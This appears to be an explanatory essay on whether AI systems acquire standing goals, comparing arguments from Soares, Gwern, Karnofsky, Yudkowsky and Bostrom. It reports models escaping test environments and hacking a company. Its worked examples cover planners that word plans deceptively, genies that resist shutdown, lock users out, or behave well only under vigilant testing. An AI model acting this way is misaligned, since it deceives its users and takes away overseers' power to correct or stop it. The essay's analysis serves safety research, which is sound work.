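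His argument starts from the unpredictability of long tasks. A research project with 20 experiments, each of which can succeed or fail, has about a million possible courses (2²⁰), so nobody can write out the whole plan beforehand, and the system has to decide what to do as the results come in. If every surprise sent it after a different target, it would rarely hit the one it started with. Training that rewards success on such tasks therefore favours systems that keep coming back to a target.

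Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less support, that the target needn't be the one the developers had in mind. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Those wants led to descendants in the conditions of the time, but the invention of birth control made it clear that descendants had never been the target. Soares thinks that an AI's target is very unlikely to be exactly what its programmers intended, and that a system trained to get past obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

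Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, claims that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. It mentions OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. In both cases the model found an unexpected way to do a task that a tester had set. The examples are good evidence of flexibility, but not of what either model would have done without a task.

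There is some evidence that success on long tasks goes with persistence and flexibility. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) tested AI agents on simple generated puzzles meant to measure skills such as persistence and adaptability, and compared the results with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, where 1 is a perfect match, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. The paper calls these results preliminary. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, which would produce high correlations even between unrelated skills. The tests also measure whether an agent can adapt when someone gives it a puzzle, so they support claims about what agents are able to do more than claims about what they will actually pursue.

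The main weakness of the training argument is that "wanting" changes meaning partway through. Suppose you ask an agent built on a language model to increase a shop's sales, and it finds ways around the obstacles it meets. The next day you ask the same agent to cut the shop's energy bill, and it does the same. In Soares's sense, it wanted higher sales on one day and a lower bill on the next. That sort of wanting is real, but you can change it by typing a new request. The claim about shutdown depends on the agent having a goal that stays the same when the request changes, and success on long tasks doesn't require one.

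The need to handle surprises isn't a reason to expect that a system able to achieve any goal will pursue one. Surprises do prevent the system from giving a complete plan in advance, but a user can ask what to do next after each one, and the system only has to answer well. The user, or a program the user wrote, can keep track of the goal.

A better defense of the argument is that a system trained on thousands of different tasks may learn to seek whatever they had in common, such as a high score or an approving grader. That would be a built-in goal, and might be a standing one. Turner's warning still applies, since a system trained with rewards may instead just learn habits that happened to earn them. On this defense, the length of the tasks no longer matters much, because a system could learn the same thing from thousands of short ones.

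The training method probably matters a great deal. Suppose a company wants an agent that can run a six-month project. It could let the agent run for six months and reward it only for the final result, or it could have a human review each hour of work and reward whatever looked like a sensible step. The second method gives the agent less reason to care about the result and more reason to do things that look sensible to a reviewer. It would also miss good ideas that the reviewer didn't understand, so it might produce a less capable agent. How much less capable is an important open question. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) makes the related argument that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text, is safer than reinforcement learning, and that many of the reasons for feeling good about current language models have been weakening.

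A review published alongside Soares's essay accepts its main point but lists three ways things could still turn out fine. A system that wants to finish a long project could also want to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Its desire to finish the project could take a form that never makes turning on its developers look attractive. Or people could decide not to build such systems and keep humans involved in the decisions. The reviewer considers all three difficult.

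Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the whole style of argument, writing in reply to the book that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with parables and analogies, where readers would expect evidence. This is a fair description of the essay, which Soares himself labels "Vague, sorry", but a vague argument can still be right. Researchers can measure whether agents that do well on long tasks are harder to redirect than agents that do badly, and that would be more useful to know.

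The training argument gives a good reason to expect systems that pursue a goal throughout a long task. To expect a standing goal, you also have to assume that the system itself acquires the target, instead of getting it from the request. That could happen, but the argument doesn't establish how likely it is.

### Demand for agents

Even if training left systems with no goals, people might add goals on purpose, because a system that acts is often more useful than one that only advises. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), where "want" refers to economic incentives rather than desires in the tools.

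Gwern was responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. In Karnofsky's description, both a tool and an agent work out which action would do best by some measure. The tool shows the user the answer, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can always stop after the calculation, and a program that stops there has no reason to trick anyone.

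Gwern's economic reply is that a human in the loop becomes the slowest part of the system. If a trading system spends half its time waiting for a human, even an infinitely fast computer can only double its speed. People also start to make more mistakes than they catch. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later the humans mostly chose between the engine's suggestions. By around 2007, they were increasingly losing games through their own errors, including clicking on the wrong square.

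Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, partly on the basis of a short proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. The proof also compares only the best possible systems. A company has to choose between systems it can build, and an agent's mistakes can do more harm because nobody reviews its actions first.

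The other reason is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. A medical trial that moves patients to the more promising treatment as results come in can reach an answer sooner than one with a fixed plan. Neural networks do better when they can choose which part of an image or sentence to concentrate on. Gwern is right about these gains, but "action" here has the very broad meaning used in reinforcement learning. A network that processes the blurry corner of a photo twice hasn't acquired a goal beyond labelling the photo. Language models also got much of their ability from predicting text that somebody else had chosen, so training that involves very little action can produce a lot of intelligence.

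The economic prediction has held up well. By 2026, companies were selling agents that take a description of a software change, edit the files, run the tests and try again if the tests fail. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement gives the same explanation as Gwern, that AI companies build agents because their users want them. Gwern was less right about people leaving the process altogether, since many programmers still read an agent's work before using it, though Gwern did expect regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow things down.

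Systems with limited goals can meet the demand for AI that acts. Gwern's example is that we don't want good advice from Google Maps about the route, we want to be at our destination without driving. A self-driving car can do this with a goal that ends on arrival. Passengers wouldn't want a car that also pursued goals of its own, so in this respect the market discourages such systems.

But some of the goals people want agents to pursue have no end point. Gwern's example for the stock market is "a money pump spitting cash at us", and a company might want an agent that keeps its website online. Switching the agent off would interfere with standing goals like these. They are less worrying than goals that appear by accident in training, because the customer chose them and can normally change them. Demand is therefore strong evidence that systems will have goals that come with a task, some evidence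 that they will have standing goals customers ask for, and very little evidence that they will develop goals nobody asked for.

### Goals that users supply

All the arguments so far try to show something about the system. But a system can do a lot of damage while pursuing someone else's goal, and this only requires that:

- the system can pursue a goal for as long as a task lasts
- someone gives it a goal that is harmful, or a harmless one that it can reach by harmful means
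- the harm happens before the task ends.

The system doesn't even need to be an agent at the start. Take a language model that only answers questions. A short program can prompt it for the next step towards some goal, carry out the step, report the result and repeat until the goal is reached. Neither would count as pursuing much by itself, but together they adjust to obstacles and persist. Karnofsky's separation between calculating and acting therefore protects people only if nobody connects the two again. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models used as tools don't directly create AIs that threaten our existence, but that people will make agents anyway because machine-learning researchers love making things, and that the models' skill at planning will speed things up once agents arrive.

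Suppose a criminal tells an agent to steal a hospital's patient records by Friday. The patients' privacy is still lost after the agent's goal ends on Friday. Harmless goals can cause trouble too. In July 2026, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a group of OpenAI models that were supposed to be taking a test broke out of the test environment and hacked into the company Hugging Face.

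A goal with a deadline also gives a system some of the instrumental reasons on Bostrom's list, though only until the deadline. Suppose an agent has 72 hours of work to do, and taking over a second computer would stop its work for six hours but double its speed afterwards. It would then finish in 42 hours. The same plan would turn a four-hour job into an eight-hour one, and it saves time only on jobs longer than 12 hours. As people give agents longer tasks, more plans like this become worthwhile, even though the agents still have no standing goals.

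Showing that a system is a tool doesn't show that it is harmless, because even a tool that nobody has turned into an agent can do harm if enough people follow its advice. Gwern mentions that navigation apps can make traffic worse by sending each driver down the route that is fastest for that driver. This isn't an example of pursuit, because no one is trying to cause a traffic jam.

The argument from supplied goals has the least demanding premises of the four and is the easiest to defend, but its conclusion is also weaker. It doesn't imply that a system will turn on the person who gave it the task or continue once the task is over. How much harm to expect on this argument depends on who has access to capable systems, how often those systems refuse, and whether anyone is watching. Someone could reasonably accept the argument in full and still think an AI takeover is very unlikely. The exception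 is a user who supplies an open-ended goal, since an instruction to make as much money as possible forever gives the system a standing goal.

### Comparing the arguments

| Argument | Kind of goal it supports | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | None by itself. It makes a system pursue an existing goal more consistently | Very capable systems whose preferences between outcomes stay inconsistent or incomplete |
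| Training on long tasks | A goal for the length of the task. A standing goal only if the target stays the same when the request changes | Agents that do well on long tasks without adapting to obstacles. Against a standing goal: agents that a new request fully redirects |
| Demand | A goal for a task, and standing goals that customers ask for | Customers who keep choosing tools that only advise, even when agents are as cheap and reliable |
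| Goals that users supply | A goal for a task, or a standing goal if the user sets one | Agents that reliably refuse harmful tasks and avoid harmful means, even on long tasks and under pressure |

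## How to tell whether a planner pursues the goal it plans for

Suppose a village that floods most winters uses a computer program to plan how to keep the river out. The program compares thousands of plans, estimates how likely each one is to work, prints the best one and stops. It doesn't order sandbags or phone the council.

"This program can keep the village dry" is true as a claim about ability, as long as someone carries out the plan the program prints. It is harder to judge as a claim about pursuit. The program chooses a plan because of its consequences, which looks like the first mark of pursuit, but all it does is print, and it would print whichever plan ranked highest.

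People who agree on all of this still disagree about whether the program pursues the goal of a dry village. Some think it only answers a question about that goal. Others think that searching for ways to bring about an outcome is already a kind of pursuit, or at least as dangerous as pursuit. The answer probably depends on what the search scores.

### Answering a question about a goal

The case for treating such a program as a mere answerer comes from a charity review. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky of GiveWell explained why he didn't recommend the institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked. One of his objections was that it neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

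An agent acts on its calculation, while a tool only summarises it for the user, including what would probably happen along the way and which other actions scored well. Neither calculating nor summarising is an instruction to maximise anything, so Karnofsky calls it a category error to say that the tool "wants" something. He grants that you could fit a utility function to Google Maps, but the program doesn't work by maximising one.

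A tool can still be wrong, for example by misinterpreting the question and ranking a bad plan first. But it gains nothing when the user accepts its results, and if the villagers dislike the plan, they can change the settings and get another one.

Karnofsky's tool differs from two other designs that people were discussing at the time. One was a hostile AI that humans lock in a box and question, and the other was an AI whose designers had carefully given it a wish to be helpful. The tool has no wishes, good or bad, so humans don't need to lock it up. Karnofsky thought most existing software already worked this way or easily could. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its best candidate answers with a score for each.

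Yudkowsky's article on the orthogonality thesis gives some support to this view, although he was making a different point. He imagines an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a policy would produce, or searching for a policy that produces a lot of them. He uses this to argue that an agent that tries to make paperclips for their own sake could exist, since it would only have to answer questions that minds can answer.

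We could answer the alien's questions for the money, without caring about paperclips, and a student could answer them in an exam just to get a good grade. A paperclip enthusiast could reason in the same way, so you can't tell from an excellent plan for making paperclips whether the person or system that wrote it wants any.

All three of these people want something, though, or they wouldn't do the sums. The exam prompts the student to do them, and the villagers' request prompts the flood program to search, but the program needs nothing beyond that request to start.

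Karnofsky's argument is most convincing for software in which a programmer wrote the calculating step and the reporting step separately. He suspected that intelligence always involves considering and scoring actions before carrying any out, but he wasn't highly confident. A language model writes a plan a word or so at a time, and no programmer wrote one line of code that scores plans and another that reports the highest-scoring one. Research is needed to find out whether something like a score exists inside the model and, if so, what it measures.

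### The search as the source of danger

In a reply to Karnofsky later in 2012, Yudkowsky argued that "just show people the plan" sounds simple only because it is in English, and that problems appear when someone tries to specify it exactly.

A planner may report a plan that its user can't understand or check. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein would cure cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein would even fold as predicted. To produce plans that the user can understand, the program needs a model of the user, and it has to choose among possible explanations by how each would affect the user's beliefs.

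He also showed that the designer's choice of effect matters. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. A program designed only to give the patient true beliefs might report, accurately, that he is certain to die soon, without regard for what he does in his despair. If the program is instead designed only to bring about a good result, it might print something false when acting on the falsehood would lead to a result it rates as good.

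In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Ngo suggested a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system would use to select those plans. He also doubted that having people read the plans first would make much difference. If a superintelligence designs a tiny machine, a laboratory receives the same DNA sequences for building it whether the system sends them directly or a person reads them and retypes them into an email.

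Ngo compared a planner to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. The visual cortex recognises objects without choosing what to see for the sake of the consequences, and he suggested that a planner might choose plans in a similar way. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for water that isn't wet. A plan is a path to an outcome, he argued, so anything that reliably finds good plans is selecting for outcomes, whatever it is made of. He had earlier described a hypothetical faulty time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. It has no thoughts or desires, but you wouldn't want to follow its instructions. He thought the danger lies in "the work you're trying to do", not in how a system does it.

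*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an essay about this exchange, briefly makes the same point. It argues that the problem is the difficulty of the search, and that it is a mistake to attribute the problem to the AI that decides and acts. Anyone who wants a very powerful plan has to specify a search that finds powerful plans but leaves out the ones that kill everyone, which is hard whether or not the program running the search can act.

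A dangerous plan isn't evidence that its planner pursues the goal. Yudkowsky seems right that a plan can be dangerous whoever or whatever produced it. If the village carries out a plan that sends the river through a nearby school, the school floods, whether the plan came from an engineer, a tool or a time machine. But whether the planner pursues the goal affects what to expect from it next. A program that pursues the goal of keeping the village dry may hide its plan's drawbacks or propose the plan again after the villagers reject it. A program that only finds plans won't do either, though its plans may have terrible drawbacks that neither it nor the villagers detected.

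Ngo made nearly this distinction. He imagined giving a planner a hypothetical situation. The plan it returns would achieve the goal if the situation were real, but the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. In a later summary, he described such a system as doing consequentialist reasoning "without itself being a consequentialist". On his account, a consequentialist needs problem-solving skills (the ability reading) and must also use them to choose actions that achieve its goals (the pursuit reading).

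Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner is a coherent idea and that it would be noticeably less dangerous. He had three reservations:

- Training might not produce it. Just as evolution didn't produce people who care only about leaving descendants, training on hypothetical problems might produce a system that cares about more than hypothetical problems.
- A plan that would kill its readers in the imaginary situation might also kill them in the real one.
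- Somebody could describe the real world to the planner as its next hypothetical situation. The planner would then be dangerous without any change inside it.

Soares, who was moderating, pointed out that writing a plan is still different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the planner is only one line of code away from the frightening kind of system.

The remark that one extra line would make a planner pursue a goal is a good reason for caution about who has access to a planner. It also shows that the pursuit would come from the added line. The planner has the same skills without that line, but only the combined system acts on the real world for the sake of the outcome.

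### What the search scores

Neither side's view covers every planner, because "the plan most likely to keep the village dry" can mean either the plan most likely to work if the villagers carry it out, or the plan that, once printed, is most likely to result in a dry village. The two differ because villagers don't always do what a printout recommends.

Suppose the program has narrowed its search to three plans. The first turns the cricket field into a basin that fills when the river rises. It would almost certainly work, but the villagers love cricket. The second clears the ditches and fits flood-proof doors, which is cheap and popular but less effective. The third digs a channel that is described in the printout as carrying the water safely away, but it would carry the water into the next village.

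| Plan | Chance it works if carried out | Chance the villagers adopt it as described | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood basin on the cricket field | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Clear ditches and flood-proof doors | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Channel, with a misleading description | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

If the program scores plans by the chance that they work when carried out, the basin scores highest, at 0.95. If it multiplies this by the chance that the villagers adopt the plan, the channel scores highest, at 0.76. Both versions of the program have the same information about rivers and the same written goal, and neither aims to harm the next village. The extra factor alone makes the misleading printout score highest.

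The program without the factor fits Karnofsky's description of a tool. It works out what would happen if the villagers followed each plan, but ignores whether printing the plan will get them to follow it. It prints the basin plan even though the villagers will probably throw it away. The program with the factor treats its printout as an action and chooses it because it will probably lead to a dry village. If the villagers grew tired of cricket, it might print something else. It also gets around an obstacle by predicting that they would object to flooding their neighbours and wording the plan so that they won't object. So it shows the first mark of pursuit, and some of the second, even though it acts only by printing.

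Developers have a respectable reason to count adoption. The program that ignores it gives advice that leads to a dry village only 19% of the time, and a good human adviser also considers what the client will agree to. Most of the harm in the example comes from letting the search choose the wording as well as the plan. If an honest description of the channel cut the chance of adoption from 0.95 to 0.3, the channel's product would be 0.24, and the program would recommend the ditches, whose product is 0.54. A sensible engineer would probably have recommended the ditches too.

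A developer could therefore have a separate part of the program describe every plan in the same fixed format, and count a plan's chance of adoption only under that description. That should help a good deal, but a search through thousands of plans will still favour any plan whose drawbacks the format leaves out.

Developers could also score plans only by whether the reader approves. The channel wins again, with 0.95, but a plan with no chance of working would beat it if the villagers liked that plan slightly more. A program with this score pursues approval, and it considers the village's lack of water only so far as doing so helps it get approval. Ngo and Yudkowsky both saw this as a way that training could go wrong. Training a planner on people's ratings of its plans rewards plans that get good ratings, which aren't always good plans.

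### Testing a planner

The three-plan example suggests first checking whether the score counts the effects of the program's own output. If you can read the code, you can check whether any part of the score depends on the reader. In a trained system nobody wrote the score down, so you have to test for this by changing the facts about the reader and keeping everything else the same.

For example, a tester could ask the program twice to describe the channel, mentioning the first time that many villagers have cousins in the next village, and the second time that the two villages have been feuding for a century. If the program mentions the water's destination only when told of the feud, it is probably choosing its words to get the plan adopted. Mentioning the destination both times would be evidence against this. A change in the recommended plan would be much weaker evidence, because a villager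 who mentions a love of cricket may be adding a condition to the request.

Another check is whether the program acts to improve its own search. Suppose it could find a plan with a 0.97 chance of working, instead of 0.95, if it had another ten years of rainfall records and a thousand more computers. In Karnofsky's version of this problem, the tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, it prints what to collect and why, and leaves the collecting to people. He would allow a few safe actions chosen beforehand, such as looking things up through a search service, and would add more after experience showed that human review of a step was unnecessary. He thought a tool could take part in improving its own code if the process stopped after a set number of rounds.

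A program that rented the thousand computers without asking would fail this test, since it would be selecting actions because they lead to a better search. That isn't the same as pursuing a dry village, as the program may be pursuing only a good answer, whether or not anyone uses it. Some improvement of the search is useful and perhaps necessary, so in practice the test should look at limits that people set in advance. In his 2012 reply Yudkowsky gave the example of Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists needed decades of mathematics and a new program run on a cluster of computers to solve every position in at most 20 moves. A planner that beat their best work would have to invent new methods and write its own code. It would pass the test if it did this within the time, data and machines it was given.

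The period the score covers also matters. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists two ways a system that only answers questions could still cause trouble: it might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world in ways that make later questions easier to answer. A planner scored on the accuracy of all its forecasts would have a reason to recommend putting the river in a concrete pipe, since a pipe is much easier to forecast than a river. If the score covers only the present question, the planner gains nothing from making the next one easier.

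The tester should also find out whether anything keeps running after the planner prints its plan. The villagers could reject the channel and wait. A program that has halted does nothing, and if they run it again with the same inputs, it makes the same recommendation, apart from any randomness in the search. If the planner returns on its own a week later with the same channel, now called a "wildlife corridor", it shows the third mark of pursuit, persistence after a failure.

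Erasing the program's memory between requests makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Yudkowsky pointed out to Ngo that limiting how much of the past a system can use will fail if the data it still sees leak information about past events. In the village, the program might next time read the minutes of the council meeting that rejected the channel. People can also make the planner persistent by prompting it in a loop. If they connect it to equipment that digs whatever it recommends, they have built something close to a genie, a system that carries out a command and then waits for the next one.

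Finally, someone has to check the plan and carry it out. Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed in November 2021 about how much protection this gives. Shah argued that a system that only states plans raises the level of intelligence at which disaster becomes possible, because a catastrophic plan would have to be so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't realise where it was leading. Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world, and he thought the system would be practically useless if they aren't. He gave the example of megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators that put trillions of atoms in place. No human could check what all of those instructions would do.

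Shah's argument is stronger for the kind of plan a village might want, while Yudkowsky's is stronger in the case of the atoms. Ngo had suggested staying in the safer range by training planners that can output only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky answered that the danger depends on how hard the plan was to find, and that he could easily write a safe program that printed an instruction to save the world. A short plan does leave less room for a hidden step, because people have to work out the details themselves, but it is only useful if they can.

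Checking plans can also change which one a planner prints, if the planner's score counts adoption. Suppose the villagers announce that an engineer will review every plan, and that she spots the channel's real destination nine times out of ten. The chance that they adopt the channel falls from 0.95 to about 0.095, its score falls to about 0.08, and the program prints the plan for the ditches. The basin-choosing program still prints the same plan, because its score doesn't include the villagers' reaction. But if the search is large enough, the program that counts adoption may find a fourth plan, with a drawback that the engineer doesn't know how to look for.

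## How to tell whether a command-executing system has a standing goal

If the villagers connected the flood program to an excavator, it would dig the channel it recommended, stop, and wait for their next request. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a system like this a **genie** and contrasted it with a **sovereign**, which has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives. A sovereign responsible for the valley's water might dig the channel, then buy the land upstream and start preparing for floods a century away.

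The definition of "sovereign" in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, is more modest than the word suggests. It includes an AI with an ordinary office job, and it would include you if you were artificial.

Bostrom thought that genies and sovereigns were more alike than they seem. A sovereign might have the final goal of obeying the spirit of the commands people would have given if they had built a genie instead, and it would then act just like a genie. So observing that a system carries out commands and waits between them isn't enough to tell whether it has a standing goal.

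### Two ways to build a genie

A **one-command genie** adopts each command as its goal until the job is done, then has no goal until someone gives it another command. A **standing-goal genie** always has the same goal, which is to satisfy its users' commands. If told to drain a field, it does so because that satisfies a command, and afterwards it waits because it has no better way to satisfy more commands.

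Both designs contain something permanent. Even the one-command genie needs a rule such as "take the newest command as your goal", which stays in its program between jobs. But this rule only determines what the system does when a command arrives. It doesn't rank possible futures. Similarly, a woman who always keeps her promises follows a permanent rule, but she doesn't make easy promises to increase the number she keeps. Someone whose goal was to keep as many promises as possible would have a reason to do that.

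Bostrom proposed something like the one-command design for oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. He suggested giving an oracle the goal of answering a single question and then terminating, so that it would have no reason to try to get easier questions. To ask another question, the user would reset the machine and run the same program again.

### A hundred commands

Suppose a genie expects 100 commands. If it simply obeys, it satisfies 90 of them, because the other ten are too hard. If it steers its users towards easier commands, for instance by making difficult ones sound risky, it satisfies 99. If somebody switches it off at the start, it satisfies none.

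A standing-goal genie that wants to satisfy as many commands as possible has a reason to steer, because it would satisfy 99 commands by steering and 90 otherwise. It also has a reason to stay on. If there is a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off at the start, obeying satisfies 81 commands on average. If it disabled the switch and bungled three commands while doing so, it would still satisfy 87.

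A genie that pursues only its current command has no goal between commands, so it has no reason then to avoid being switched off or to make later jobs easier. During its forty-first job, it has a reason to finish that job, but making the forty-second easier wouldn't help with that.

A genie's incentives depend on the exact wording of its standing goal. A genie that wants to leave as few commands *unsatisfied* as possible leaves ten if it obeys, one if it steers and none if it is off, because people don't give commands to a machine that is off. It would therefore have a reason to get somebody to switch it off, or to break its own microphone. If the goal covers only the commands that users would have given without the genie's influence, it has no reason to steer, because the easier requests it could steer them toward no longer count. It still has a reason to stay on, even when ordered to shut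 down, because obeying that one command would mean failing to satisfy about 90 others.

You could test whether a command-executing system has a standing goal by giving it the same command in two trials and changing what it expects to happen afterwards. In one trial, you tell it that a hundred more commands will follow, and in the other, that you will scrap it as soon as it finishes. A system that pursues only the current command should do the job the same way both times. A system with a standing goal may also advise you on which jobs to give it next, but only if it expects more jobs.

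This test can miss a careful standing-goal genie. Suppose its owners would scrap it for steering, and would notice the steering before the first command with probability *p*. Steering then satisfies 99 × (1 − *p*) commands on average, which is more than the 90 satisfied by obeying only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. A genie that believes its chance of being caught is higher than that will obey, so testers will see the same behaviour from both designs. Good behaviour in front of vigilant testers is therefore weak evidence that a genie has no standing goal.

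### What can go wrong with a one-command genie

A genie that has no goal between commands can still be dangerous while it carries out a command. Bostrom warned that a superintelligent genie that followed the literal meaning of its commands might kill its user and the rest of humanity the first time anyone used it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives a much smaller example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

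The genie may also resist when its user tries to cancel a command. Suppose a woman tells her genie to paint her car pink, and the genie thinks there is a 30% chance she will change her mind halfway through. If it is certain to finish unless she interrupts, locking her out of the garage raises its chance of success from 70% to 100%. Bostrom pointed out that a "stop" command works only if the failure is benign. If carrying out the present command has become the genie's final goal, it will ignore a later command to stop.

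Even a genie built so that it must obey the newest command could act to prevent anyone from issuing another, as Bostrom points out in a footnote. While it is painting a car pink, its goal is still a pink car, and it can foresee that hearing "stop" would get in the way. The rule about new commands doesn't prevent this, because it takes effect only once a new command arrives.

The effects of a command can also outlast the goal. While painting the car, the genie might write a small program that orders more paint whenever stocks are low. The genie stops when the car is done, but the program keeps ordering paint. The genie never had a standing goal, but it has left behind a system that does. A check on whether a genie has stopped should therefore include whatever it set up during the job.

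### Limits on the task

The obvious remedy is to limit the job: the woman could allow the genie two days and £200, and tell it to stop when the car looks pink. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a proposal, favoured by Yudkowsky, to build such limits into the whole system. A task-directed AI would follow a series of human orders, each of which it could complete with a limited amount of effort and resources. The article equates this with Bostrom's genie but adds an important condition, that the system must not keep rating a finished task more highly as it puts in more effort. Otherwise the genie would have a reason to keep adding coats of paint, just as Bostrom's paperclip agent had a reason to keep recounting.

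Limiting effort usually lowers quality somewhat. A second coat of paint might have been worth the money, and a genie with a tight deadline has a reason to cut corners. The wording of the limit also matters. If any plan with at least a 95% chance of success counts as good enough, the genie needs a separate reason to prefer a plan that leaves the road outside open to one that closes it.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to penalise a system for its side effects, such as subtracting points for every change to the world beyond the one the user asked for. Yudkowsky thinks this is harder than it sounds, since a system with a naive penalty could rearrange the whole universe to minimise its measured impact. A heavy penalty could also rule out the most valuable jobs. Curing a disease changes millions of lives, and the system would need to tell the intended changes from the others.

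Designers could also limit the system's powers, since a genie that only paints cars doesn't need to understand nuclear physics. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* gives the principle as "don't run the search", so that designers don't have to make sure a dangerous search returns a safe answer. The main obstacle is that more ability and resources would help with nearly every task, so designers would have to remove the reason to acquire them in many different places.

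### Indifference to a new goal

Limits make a genie less likely to do harm, but they don't give it a reason to accept a change of plan. For that, designers could try to make the genie indifferent to whether someone switches it to a new goal. If it is switched, they would give it exactly the score it would otherwise have expected.

In the garage, suppose a pink car is worth 1 point and the genie has a 95% chance of finishing if nobody interrupts. Without compensation, leaving the door open is worth 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67, and locking it is worth 0.95. If an interruption instead earns the genie 0.95 points, leaving the door open is worth 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.95, which is also 0.95, so the genie gains nothing by locking it.

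The number of points the genie gets for being interrupted has to be right. A full point would give it a reason to annoy the woman until she told it to stop, while only half a point would still leave it some reason to lock the door.

Even with the right amount, indifference has drawbacks. The genie has no reason to want the woman's message to get through, so if paint fumes damage its microphone, it won't try to repair it. It will also plan as though nobody were going to interrupt. If stripping the whole car at once has a 95% chance of success and working panel by panel has a 94% chance, the genie will strip the whole car, because its score is 0.95 whether or not she stops it. If she does stop it, she is left with a bare metal car. A designer who wants the genie to prepare for being stopped, as well as be willing to stop, has to specify both.

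### The cost of asking people

Bostrom considered a genie that would describe the likely results of a command and ask for confirmation before starting. Task-directed AI relies on similar exchanges, since the system can ask its user questions before and during the job. Yudkowsky also thinks that describing one safe task, though difficult, may be easier than describing everything people value. The Arbital article describes the possible gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

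A preview is useful only if the genie can tell which details to mention. If it has misunderstood what you care about, it may leave out the thing you would object to. *Superintelligence 15* describes the narrow range of cases in which a preview would help, where the genie knows that some feature of the outcome might bother you but isn't sure that it would. Someone also has to be there to answer, so Gwern's point about the slow human in the loop applies here too. Checking in once a day slows the genie only a little, but it slows down a lot if a person has to understand every choice it makes.

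In a discussion on the Arbital page, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this drawback decisive. He argued that requiring a human for every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical, especially if the humans had to consult other AIs that needed human decisions of their own. He proposed a system that usually predicts which instruction its user would give and follows that prediction, consulting the real user only occasionally. He claimed that it would fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or if the original genie would have failed catastrophically too. He expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, since even a crude model of a person would predict that he wouldn't order his own death.

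Yudkowsky replied that predicting people well enough is much harder than it looks. A cautious genie could make a burrito without predicting what humans would think about the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society. He also worried that a powerful system might find a proposal that would kill its user but that the user would approve by mistake.

Their disagreement is mostly about how good the predictions would be, which neither could measure. Christiano's system need not have a standing goal, because each predicted instruction could become a temporary goal, just as a real one does. But it would be much harder to check whether it had a standing goal. People can watch whether the genie does anything without a command when it pauses, but they can't do that with a system that acts on predicted instructions during the pauses.

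The other drawback of obedience is that a genie's users hold great power for as long as they use it, and the Arbital article warns that this may tempt them. Bostrom saw this as an argument in favour of sovereigns, which designers could build so that no person or group had special influence over them. But such a system would resist attempts to correct it, which would be a very serious problem if its goal were slightly wrong.

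### Which kind of genie language models resemble

A 2024 Quillette article on the tenth anniversary of Bostrom's book classed ChatGPT as an oracle and the custom versions that OpenAI released in November 2023 as genies, because users could link them to actions. The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 are even closer to genies, since they take a request, change the files and stop.

A language model's idleness between messages doesn't show whether it has a standing goal, because in the usual setup the surrounding software doesn't run the model between messages. Evidence of such a goal would have to come from the model's answers, for example if it nudged users towards the requests it handles best.

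OpenAI's published descriptions mostly call for a one-command genie. The October 2025 *Model Spec* allows the assistant to pursue only goals that follow from applicable instructions, and forbids it from adopting others, such as preserving itself, evading shutdown or accumulating computing power. If two instructions from sources with the same authority conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one, so a user who says "stop" has changed the task.

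The same document has versions of most of the remedies. Before working on its own, the assistant must agree with the user on a scope, including acceptable costs and a time after which it stops until the user confirms a new scope. In one example, a user wants to book a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, then asks for approval before booking anything. Any other agents it delegates work to must respect the same scope and any request to stop, which addresses the problem with the paint-ordering program. Before an irreversible step, it should take precautions such as making backups in case someone shuts it down partway through, which the genie that stripped the whole car had no reason to do.

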